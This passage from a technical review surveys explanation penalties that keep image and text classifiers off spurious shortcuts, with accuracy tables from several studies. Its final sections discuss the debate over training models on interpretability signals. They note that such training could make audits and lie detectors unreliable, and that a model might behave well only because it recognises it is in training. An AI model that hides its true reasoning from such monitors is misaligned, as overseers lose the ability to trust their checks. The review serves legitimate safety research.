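| Interval bounds + gradient penalty | 88.1% | 70.1% | 70.9% | 76.0% |
| R4, sampled | 88.9% | 69.5% | 78.2% | 66.5% |
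| R4, gradient ascent | 89.5% | 70.5% | 66.7% | 79.2% |
| R4, certified | 94.7% | 78.1% | 71.5% | 82.3% |

The certified version did best on three of the four. Penalising the average gradient over noisy copies hardly improved on the original penalty, so R4's use of the maximum seems to matter, since positive and negative gradients can cancel in an average. Some results varied widely between runs. On the leaves, the standard deviation was 20.6 points for the gradient penalty and 29.2 for sampled R4, but only 1.1 for the certified version.

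R4 also beat the original penalty on the fifth dataset, the text version of Decoy MNIST. On the sixth, the ImageNet photographs, the gradient-ascent version kept ordinary accuracy at 99.1% and raised relative core sensitivity from 48.5 to 68.5. This measure compares the harm from noise in core regions with that from noise in irrelevant ones, and its best value is 100. The original penalty raised it only to 51.6, and accuracy fell to 95.5%.

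On Decoy MNIST, certified R4 also restricted the core feature less than the gradient penalty did. Ghitu and colleagues calculated how much each gradient could vary near an input, as the gap between its upper and lower limits. With certified R4, the average gap was 0.9 in the decoy region and 39.4 elsewhere. With the gradient penalty, it was 4.4 in the decoy region and 7.7 elsewhere.

### Weight decay, imperfect masks and deeper networks

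Ghitu and colleagues also suspect that weight decay causes much of the success of earlier explanation penalties, or is at least necessary for it. When they reduced the share of images with masks and kept all other settings fixed, the worst-group accuracy of every method that used weight decay hardly changed. On Decoy MNIST, moving weight decay away from its tuned value was far more harmful than removing masks. Their ordinary networks were trained without weight decay, so part of the improvement from 22.4% to 85.4% may be unrelated to the masks.

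Certified R4, the exception, needed no weight decay on Decoy MNIST, and its accuracy collapsed only without any masks. This is good evidence that the masks caused its gain and that a small share of them was enough.

The quality of the masks mattered more than their number. Enlarging the masks on the two image decoy datasets lowered accuracy the most, because the penalty then also suppressed core features. Shifting or misplacing masks also lowered accuracy, especially on Decoy Derm, where the masks are larger, while shrinking them had little effect. If an annotator is unsure where a shortcut ends, it is therefore safer to mark too little than too much. Rao and colleagues found that their energy loss still worked well with enlarged boxes, but their boxes marked the object, so enlarging them reduced the penalised area.

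The certified version does not scale well to larger networks. Its best result on Decoy MNIST came from a network with a single hidden layer, and accuracy fell rapidly with more layers, although the gradients in the masked region remained very stable. Extra layers make the calculated limits so loose that training restricts the network far more than necessary. The other two versions worked better on deeper networks but give no guarantee. Only they have results for ResNet-18, an 18-layer image network, and for BERT.

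### Why decoy scores are not comparable

Studies that report results on "Decoy MNIST" often use different datasets. The table gives average accuracy in five of them.

| Study | Decoy | Ordinary training | Gradient penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ross and colleagues | Corner square | 55% | 96% |
| Rieger and colleagues | Corner square | 60.1% | 99.0% |
| Friedrich and colleagues | Corner square | 78.9% | 98.8% |
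| Heo and colleagues | Half the image | 15.1% | 72.5% |
| Ghitu and colleagues | Corner square | 63.9% | 92.2% |

Heo and colleagues enlarged the decoy because all the methods did equally well on the original dataset. A corner square covers about 2% of the image. When half of the image reveals the label, the model can use many more pixels as a shortcut, and a penalty has to suppress all of them.

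Accuracy also depends on how the test decoys are chosen. If they are random, they match the correct digit 10% of the time, so a network that uses only the decoy scores 10%. If they always indicate a wrong digit, it scores zero. A network that follows the decoy on 60% of images and classifies the rest correctly would score 46% with random decoys and 40% with decoys that are always wrong.

Worst-group accuracy, which for Decoy MNIST is the accuracy on the hardest digit, adds another difference. In the half-image test, the gradient penalty had an average accuracy of 72.5% and a worst-group accuracy of 46.2%.

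The studies also use different networks and settings. Interval bounds with the gradient penalty reached a worst-group accuracy of 95.0% on the half-image decoy but 88.1% on the later study's corner-square version, which is easier, so dataset difficulty alone cannot explain the gap. Even on ISIC, the same method scored 65.2% in one study and 70.9% in the other. Only comparisons within one study, using the same data and equally careful tuning, show which method is better.

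### Adding adversarial training

R4 and perturbation training change only the masked region, often by large amounts, whereas adversarial training changes every pixel by a tiny amount to protect a network against deliberate attacks. *Explanation-Guided Adversarial Training for Robust and Interpretable Models* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) combines adversarial training with an explanation penalty. Its loss penalises changes in the network's predictions and Grad-CAM maps under attack, as well as differences between the maps and a guide. *Explainability-Guided Defense* (2026) describes a related loss that combines adversarial training with a gradient penalty on features judged to be spurious.

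The guide in Chen and colleagues' main experiments is a greyscale copy of the image, which requires no annotation. It trains the network to attend to bright areas, relevant or not. Hong and colleagues had used pixel brightness only as a weak alternative to learned masks.

The researchers tested the method on the four VLCS photo collections and four sets of wildlife pictures. The table gives averages over all eight, calculated from the published scores. The attack could change each pixel by up to 0.02.

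| Training method | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 13.1% |
| Full method | 56.5% |
| Full method without the guide | 58.1% |

Adversarial training produced the whole improvement, and the guide slightly reduced it. On unaltered images, average accuracy was 85.7% for the full method and 84.8% for ordinary training. Chen and colleagues argue that the guide is still worthwhile because it makes explanations more faithful, but removing the highlighted regions reduced the network's confidence more with the guide than without it on four of the eight datasets, and less on the other four.

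They also trained on one VLCS collection at a time and tested on the other three. Over the 12 pairs, their method averaged 65.9% accuracy, compared with 61.5% for ordinary training and 63.6% for a uniform gradient penalty. The uniform penalty, which uses no information about relevance, thus achieved almost half of the gain. Hong and colleagues had reported 64.6% for ordinary training on the same 12 pairs. Against that baseline, the method's gain would be 1.3 points rather than 4.4.

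Better guides did improve accuracy. For networks trained on the Caltech101 collection, replacing the greyscale guide with human annotations raised average accuracy on the other three collections from 41.3% to 47.5%. Adding heavy noise to the greyscale guide lowered average accuracy to 38.4%. Because only the guide changes, this comparison is better evidence for human annotation than the method's overall gain is.

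Chen and colleagues support the method with a bound on how much changing the background can affect the output. For a change of size $r$, the bound is the background gradient times $r$, plus $\kappa r^2/2$, where $\kappa$ limits how fast the gradient can change. In the cubic example, the gradient at the training points is zero, $\kappa$ is 3 and $r$ is 2, so the bound is 6, three times the actual change. The bound is useful only if training makes $\kappa$ small, and training against small attacks may not do that. Moving $x_2$ from 1 to 0.98 changes the cubic's output by only 0.0006, so a network could withstand such an attack and still change its answer when the whole background changes.

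## From input regions to internal concepts, 2021 to 2026

Covering a wider region around each training input does not help when the spurious feature, such as a colour cast, a texture or the tone of a text, does not occupy a separate part of the input. Any mask for it also covers the core feature, so the gradient penalty suppresses both.

A pixel mask cannot separate a spurious feature from a core one when both depend on the same pixels. Suppose that an image has two pixels, and that the overall brightness, $x_1+x_2$, is spurious and the contrast, $x_1-x_2$, is core. A model that outputs the contrast has the gradient $(1,-1)$, and one that outputs the brightness has the gradient $(1,1)$. With both pixels masked, the gradient penalty is 2 for either model. Brightening the image changes both pixels by the same amount, so its effect on the output is proportional to the sum of the two gradient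 entries. Penalising the square of that sum constrains a direction instead of a set of pixels, and the penalty is 0 for the contrast model and 4 for the brightness model.

Few features correspond to a fixed direction in pixel values. A shirt collar, for example, changes different pixels in every portrait. The later layers of a network may represent it similarly wherever it appears, so researchers applied the constraint inside the network instead.

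### Corrections to a list of objects

Stammer, Schramowski and Kersting (2020), in *Right for the Right Concept*, started from a failure of visual explanations. When a network trained on ColorMNIST mistook a 0 for a 9 because of its colour, the Grad-CAM map highlighted the 0. The map looked plausible, so a user had nothing in it to correct.

They therefore built a network with an internal representation that people can read. Its first module turns an image into a table with one row per object and columns for properties such as shape, size, colour and material. The second module predicts the class from the table alone. Integrated gradients then score every cell of the table, so a user can object to the colour of a cube without objecting to the cube. The explanation penalty is

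$$\lambda\sum_i r\big(A_i^{v},\hat e_i^{\,h}\big)+(1-\lambda)\sum_i r\big(A_i^{s},\hat e_i^{\,g}\big).$$

Here $\hat e^{\,h}$ is the explanation over the image and $\hat e^{\,g}$ is the explanation over the table. $A^v$ and $A^s$ are the user's markings on each. The function $r$ measures the disagreement between an explanation and the markings, and can be the 2017 gradient penalty or a squared difference. The researchers corrected only the explanations over the table in their experiments.

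They tested the method on CLEVR-Hans3, a set of computer-generated scenes in three classes, with 3,000 training images per class. Scenes in the first class contain a large cube and a large cylinder. The cube is always grey in training but has a random colour in the test set. Scenes in the second class contain a small metal cube and a small sphere. The sphere is always metal in training but can be rubber in the test set. The third class has no shortcut. CLEVR-Hans7 has seven classes, four of them with shortcuts. The table gives balanced accuracy on the test sets. On validation images with the shortcuts intact, every version scored at least 96%.

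| Network and feedback | CLEVR-Hans3 | CLEVR-Hans7 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary image network | 70.3% | 84.5% |
| Ordinary image network, masks of the relevant objects | 70.8% | 89.3% |
| Table-based network | 81.7% | 91.0% |
| Table-based network, corrections to the table | 91.3% | 95.0% |

Masks hardly helped on CLEVR-Hans3, where the grey cube is also the object the network should use. But more than half of the 21-point gap between the top and bottom rows came from changing the network, before any correction. Stammer and colleagues had also pre-trained the first module on similar scenes with labels for every object. The simulated corrections were the true class rules, so they specified what the network should use as well as what it should avoid.

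A single rule, that grey should never matter in any image, is closer to what a real user might supply. It largely corrected a shortcut that would otherwise have needed feedback on thousands of images, raising accuracy on the first class from 53.0% to 83.5%. But average accuracy over the three classes rose only from 81.7% to 83.3%, so average accuracy on the other two must have fallen from about 96% to 83%. The size of this side effect is uncertain because results varied widely between runs.

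### Penalising a concept direction

Most networks have no readable table. Dreyer, Pahde and colleagues (2023), in *From Hope to Safety*, instead looked for the direction in which a shortcut moves the activations of an ordinary network. The user only has to label some images as containing the shortcut ($t=1$) or not ($t=0$), without marking where it is. With $a(x)$ for the activations of a chosen layer and bars for averages, the direction is

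$$h=\sum_{x,t}\big(a(x)-\bar a\big)\big(t-\bar t\,\big).$$

A neuron has a large entry in $h$ if its activation rises and falls with the label. With $\tilde f$ for the part of the network after the chosen layer, the penalty is

$$\big(\nabla_a\tilde f(a(x))\cdot h\big)^2 .$$

The product inside the bracket is the rate at which the output changes as the activations move along $h$. It plays the same role as the sum of gradient entries in the two-pixel example. The researchers freeze every layer up to the chosen one, so that $h$ keeps its meaning, and fine-tune the rest for ten passes through the data.

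Earlier work usually trained a linear classifier to separate activations with the concept from those without it, and used the classifier's weights as the direction. Such a *concept activation vector* can point the wrong way. Suppose a shortcut adds 1 to the first of two neurons, and both neurons contain the same random noise. The classifier can cancel the noise by subtracting the second neuron from the first, which gives the direction $(1,-1)$. But the shortcut moves the activations along $(1,0)$, which the formula for $h$ also gives. If the rest of the network outputs the sum of the two neurons, its gradient is $(1,1)$, so the penalty along $(1,-1)$ is zero even though the shortcut raises the output by 1.

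Dreyer and colleagues found a similar error in practice. They added known artefacts to images and compared the average change in activations with each estimated direction. In VGG-16, an image network, the cosine similarity was above 0.9 for directions from their formula and below 0.6 for directions from the linear classifiers.

They tested the penalty on four shortcuts. They brightened the hand X-rays of one age group, hid a message in the least significant bits of skin-lesion photographs, and stamped the time on ImageNet pictures of tench, a fish. The fourth occurred naturally in a set of celebrity portraits, where people with visible collars are rarely blond. The table gives VGG-16's accuracy on test images that contain the shortcut. The brightening and the hidden message have no specific location, so for these the mask for the gradient penalty covered the whole image. "Shortcut added to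 activations" is an existing method that moves the activations of all training images along $h$, so that the direction no longer predicts the label.

| Training method | Brightness | Hidden message | Timestamp | Collar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 49.8% | 34.9% | 43.5% | 82.8% |
| Gradient penalty | 49.8% | 42.8% | 49.6% | 91.2% |
| Shortcut added to activations | 69.0% | 49.5% | 60.9% | 90.4% |
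| Penalty along concept direction | 77.7% | 57.0% | 62.6% | 92.6% |

The gradient penalty did not improve accuracy on the brightened X-rays, while the penalty along $h$ brought it to within about a point of the 78.8% scored on unaltered ones. The penalty along $h$ only partly corrected for the hidden message, since accuracy stayed below the 74.3% that the same network scored on clean photographs. With the collars, which a mask can cover, it beat the gradient penalty by 0.6 to 2.0 points across three types of network.

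The correction sometimes reduced accuracy on clean images. In EfficientNet, a more recent network, it fell from 84.2% to 78.7% for skin lesions and from 96.6% to 92.0% for portraits. Dreyer and colleagues expect some loss because the direction of a shortcut can overlap with those of useful features. They also report that the sign of the gradient along $h$ became close to random in most cases, but the penalty acts directly on that gradient, so accuracy is better evidence.

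Unlike changes to the activations, a penalty on the output can be specific to one class. The researchers taught a network to ignore timestamps when recognising a tench without making it worse at recognising digital clocks. The penalty lengthened training by about 20%, compared with 73% for the gradient penalty, because the extra gradient passes back through only a few layers. Like the 2017 penalty, though, it constrains the gradient only at the training examples.

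### Penalising activations in a marked region

A constraint on internal units can also keep the mask and drop the gradient. Zhang, Williams and Toni (2024), in *Targeted Activation Penalties Help CNNs Ignore Spurious Signals*, use the fact that the layers of a convolutional network preserve the layout of the image. For each of $L$ chosen layers, they add up the activations of all channels to get one map $A^l$, shrink the mask $M$ to the same size, and minimise

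$$\frac1L\sum_{l=1}^{L}\big\|D(M,l)\odot A^l\big\|_1$$

together with the prediction error. The function $D$ enlarges the mask by a pixel on each side before shrinking it, because units just outside the marked region also respond to what is inside. Silencing a ReLU also stops the gradient that would pass through it. Training needs only first derivatives. VGG-16 completed 11.8 training steps per second with this penalty, 12.1 with ordinary training and 2.6 with the gradient penalty. Memory use was 4.4, 4.4 and 9.7 gigabytes respectively.

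Zhang and colleagues put text tags on 5,232 chest X-rays of children, "ABC" for healthy and "XYZ" for pneumonia, and swapped the tags in the test set. They did something similar with 8,260 knee X-rays in five grades of arthritis. Three types of network trained with the activation penalty performed about as well as networks trained on X-rays without tags, and changing the tags made little difference. With the gradient penalty, one of the three networks still depended on the tags in the chest X-rays. On the knee X-rays, the gradient and influence penalties both left considerable dependence on the tags. The researchers chose the strength of each penalty using validation images with altered tags, which a developer might not have.

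They also replaced the human masks with masks made by a network pre-trained on a small clean sample, as little as 1% of the size of the training set. This network marked the pixels to which its output was least sensitive. On the chest X-rays, these rough masks protected all three networks, whereas random masks left two of them reliant on the tags, which suggests that the content of the masks mattered. On the knee images, the rough masks were much less dependable, and even the best of the three networks still relied somewhat on the tags.

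Silencing a region removes everything in it, which is harmless for a tag in the corner of an X-ray but would erase a digit along with its colour. So although the method makes masks easier to use, it does not extend them to features that have no location, such as colour.

### Pulling a network towards medical concepts

A concept direction can also serve as a target. Corbetta, Six Dijkstra and colleagues (2025), in *In-hoc Concept Representations to Regularise Deep Learning in Medical Imaging*, add the term

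$$1-\cos\big(a(x),\,\Pi a(x)\big),$$

where $\Pi a(x)$ is the part of the activations that lies in the space spanned by the chosen concept directions. If the activations are $(3,4)$ and the only concept points along the first axis, the cosine is 3/5 and the penalty is 0.4. The activations $(-3,4)$ get the same penalty, so the term does not require the concept to be present. It pushes the network to represent differences between images in terms of the concept and little else, which is a strong demand.

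The researchers trained networks to detect diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease. They chose microaneurysms, an early sign of the disease, as the concept. They made examples of the concept by cutting lesions out of annotated images and pasting them onto images of healthy eyes. They made the contrasting examples by pasting in healthy tissue the same way, so that the two sets differed mainly in the lesions. They used 128 pairs of images, and the main training set needed no concept labels.

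Artificial markers in the training images then served as a shortcut. The method barely helped when the researchers tuned its settings on validation images with the same markers. Settings carried over from a toy dataset of coloured shapes worked much better when the markers switched classes.

The gains on real distribution shifts were small. On five retinopathy datasets from other sources, average balanced accuracy rose from 57.2% to 58.3%. The increase was statistically significant, but guessing gives 50%, so neither network would be of much use on those datasets. On the original dataset, balanced accuracy fell from 96.8% to 94.7%. The effect on ResNet152, a much deeper network, was minimal.

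As the network trains, a concept direction computed at the start may stop representing the concept. Dreyer and colleagues avoid this problem by freezing layers. Corbetta and colleagues also faced it, but recomputing the direction often made training unstable, and computing it once gave better results. In the eye images, directions from a linear classifier worked best, contrary to what Dreyer and colleagues found. A good direction for suppressing a concept may not be the best one for encouraging it.

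### Matching group averages

*BiasFlow* describes a penalty that needs no direction. It compares the average internal representation of images with and without the spurious attribute, separately within each class:

$$\frac1C\sum_{c=1}^{C}\frac{\big\|\mu(c,s{=}1)-\mu(c,s{=}0)\big\|^2}{d}.$$

Here $C$ is the number of classes, $\mu(c,s)$ is the average representation of images of class $c$ with attribute value $s$, and $d$ is the number of features. The attribute labels are the same as those group DRO uses, so the fairest comparison is with group DRO alone. Adding the penalty to group DRO raised worst-group accuracy from 74.1% to 87.5% on UrbanCars, but only from 86.3% to 88.0% on celebrity portraits, where the task is to recognise blond hair and the spurious attribute is the person's sex.

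A more revealing experiment replaced the final layer of the networks trained on portraits with a new one, trained on the original biased data while the other layers stayed frozen. With group DRO alone, worst-group accuracy dropped from 86.3% to 40.7%, about the same as for an ordinary network. With the penalty, it was 64.1%. Group DRO alone had apparently left the shortcut available to the new layer. The penalty made the shortcut harder to use but did not remove it, since a linear classifier could still identify the person's sex from the representation with 72.2% accuracy, down from 92.5%. After another 30 passes of training on all layers, worst-group accuracy was 44.4% with the penalty and 42.6% without it.

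Two other versions of the penalty were less successful. Both use a single attribute direction, the difference between the average representations of all images with the attribute and all images without it. One version requires this direction to be at right angles to the direction that separates the classes. The other reduces the variance of the representations along the attribute direction. The table gives worst-group accuracy on the portraits in a single run. "Just Train Twice" retrains a network with extra weight on the examples it first got wrong.

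| Penalty | Ordinary training | Just Train Twice | Last-layer retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.3% | 75.7% | 79.6% |
| Match averages within each class | 61.1% | 78.8% | 81.1% |
| Right angle to the class direction | 37.8% | 76.9% | 78.3% |
| Less variance along the attribute direction | 39.5% | 0.6% | 38.3% |

The failures probably occur because the attribute direction contains information about the class. Suppose that a network represents only the core feature, as +1 for one class and −1 for the other, and that 90% of images with the attribute but only 10% of those without it belong to the first class. The average is then 0.8 for images with the attribute and −0.8 for those without it. The apparent attribute direction is therefore the core feature, and removing variance along it removes what the network needs. Within each class, images with and without the attribute have the same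 average, so the penalty that matches these averages is zero.

Even the best version affects related features. With group DRO, a linear classifier's accuracy for lipstick fell from 88.4% to 67.8%, while its accuracy for narrow eyes, which are almost unrelated to sex in these portraits, stayed at about 85%. This doesn't matter for a model that only has to recognise hair colour, but it would for one with several uses. A network can also lower the penalty without changing any prediction, by shrinking its representations and enlarging the final layer's weights to compensate. Shrinking the representations tenfold reduces the penalty a hundredfold.

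### Selecting what a language model learns

The text used to fine-tune a large language model contains many features that nobody could mask. *Intentionally designing the future of AI* (2026), by Goodfire, a company that develops interpretability tools, gives the example of arithmetic solutions written in the voice of a pirate. A model trained on them gets better at arithmetic and also starts to talk like a pirate. Goodfire wants to separate these two effects during training, an aim it calls "intentional design".

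It splits each update into parts with the help of a *sparse autoencoder*, a network that rewrites a model's activations as a combination of many directions, ideally with one recognisable meaning each. With $v_i$ for the direction of feature $i$, $s_{i}(t)$ for its strength at token $t$ and $g_t$ for the gradient with respect to the activations there, its score for a text of $T$ tokens is

$$\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}s_i(t)\,\big(v_i\cdot g_t\big).$$

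This is again a gradient along a concept direction. Dreyer and colleagues use it to measure how much the output depends on a concept, while here it estimates how training on the text would change the model's use of a concept. In the pirate example, the features with notable scores included encouraging language and sentences beginning with "So", neither of which is related to arithmetic.

Acting on the scores is harder than computing them. According to Goodfire, deleting the pirate directions from the gradient fails because the model still learns the behaviour in another way. The company says other algorithms can select what the model learns, though so far mostly for simple behaviours. The approach also depends on the quality of the directions, and sparse autoencoders miss structure that does not lie along straight lines.

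*Concept ablation fine-tuning*, which Goodfire cites as an inspiration, removes chosen concepts from a model's activations during fine-tuning. It aims to influence how the model generalises from its training examples, for instance to prevent emergent misalignment, which *TAME* also addressed. Nanda, who took part in this work, writes in *It is reasonable to research how to use model internals in training* (2026) that it "seems to somewhat work".

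Nanda's explanation for when such methods work also fits the results on images. Gradient descent tends to take the easiest route to a lower loss. An intervention has to be extremely robust if defeating it is the only way to do well on the training data. If the data also allow another solution, the intervention only has to make the unwanted one less attractive. In Decoy MNIST, the shapes of the digits provide an easy alternative, and the gradient penalty worked. It failed on the colour images of sugar beet leaves, where the core feature was hard to detect.

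### The dispute over training with interpretability tools

In early 2026, AI safety researchers argued over Goodfire's plans. *Goodfire and Training on Interpretability* (2026) describes the general risk that optimising a model against a reading of its internals may eventually make the reading unreliable. Some researchers would therefore keep interpretability out of training and use it only to audit finished models, just as developers keep test data out of training.

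In defence of research into training on a model's internals, Nanda argues that some goals may be much easier to specify with access to them. For example, developers may want a model to act for the right reasons, rather than behave well only because it recognises that it is in training. All training optimises an imperfect stand-in for what developers want, and Nanda sees no reason in principle to allow training on behaviour but forbid training on internals. Which of the two holds up better under optimisation is an empirical question that would go unanswered if the research were forbidden.

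Nanda also doubts that any audit is yet dependable enough to need protecting. Nanda does not trust any existing lie detector for language models and regards the interpretability results in Anthropic's published model assessments as experimental. This weakens the objection for now, but the objection would still matter if audits improved and developers came to rely on them.

Goodfire accepts that the tension is real and proposes using one set of interpretability tools for training and a different set for testing. In its work on hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact), it trained a model further using rewards from a detector that read a frozen copy of the model. Goodfire reports that hallucinations became rarer and that the detector still worked on the trained model. This is encouraging, but it concerns one behaviour and comes from a company whose strategy depends on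 this kind of training working. Different tools may also share weaknesses, and the more they share, the less a test with the second tool can reveal.

Part of the disagreement is about what the research will lead to. Nanda expects developers of the most advanced models to be slow to adopt such methods, because changing their training systems is difficult and risky. A commenter on the same post replied that the necessary changes would take a few days. Byrnes later published a qualified defence of such training, *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training*, and the argument was still going months afterwards, in July 2026.

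### Saliency penalties as a testbed

In 2022, before this dispute, Quintin had suggested using explanation penalties to study the question. Many proposals for making advanced AI safe include using interpretability to guide training. They usually assume tools that can follow a model's internal computations, but in 2022 no such tool could supervise a whole training run. Saliency maps could, because they are quick to compute. They are also unreliable, but Quintin counts this as a reason to study them, because better future tools will probably be imperfect too. Even if no specific finding carries over, researchers can learn how to measure what an intervention changed in a model and how people can best give feedback on explanations.

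Quintin's main conclusion from the literature was that developers should train the model to fit the explanation method, as well as look for a method that suits any model. If a saliency map marks part of an input as unimportant, disrupting that part should hardly affect the output, and training can enforce this. One example, saliency-guided Q-networks, trains a network for simulated control tasks to base its estimates on high-saliency pixels and to predict its own saliency maps, without human markings. The reported improvements in unfamiliar surroundings were so large that Quintin suspected some other cause.

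Experimenters who plant a shortcut in the testbed can test whether a model relies on it by changing it, without trusting any explanation. This is mostly not possible with language models, because a concept such as honesty is harder to change than a grey square. Still, explanation penalties have already provided a small trial of Goodfire's proposal to use separate tools for training and testing. Ferreira and colleagues checked attributions that were not guided during training and found that the improvements were largely confined to the attribution that was.
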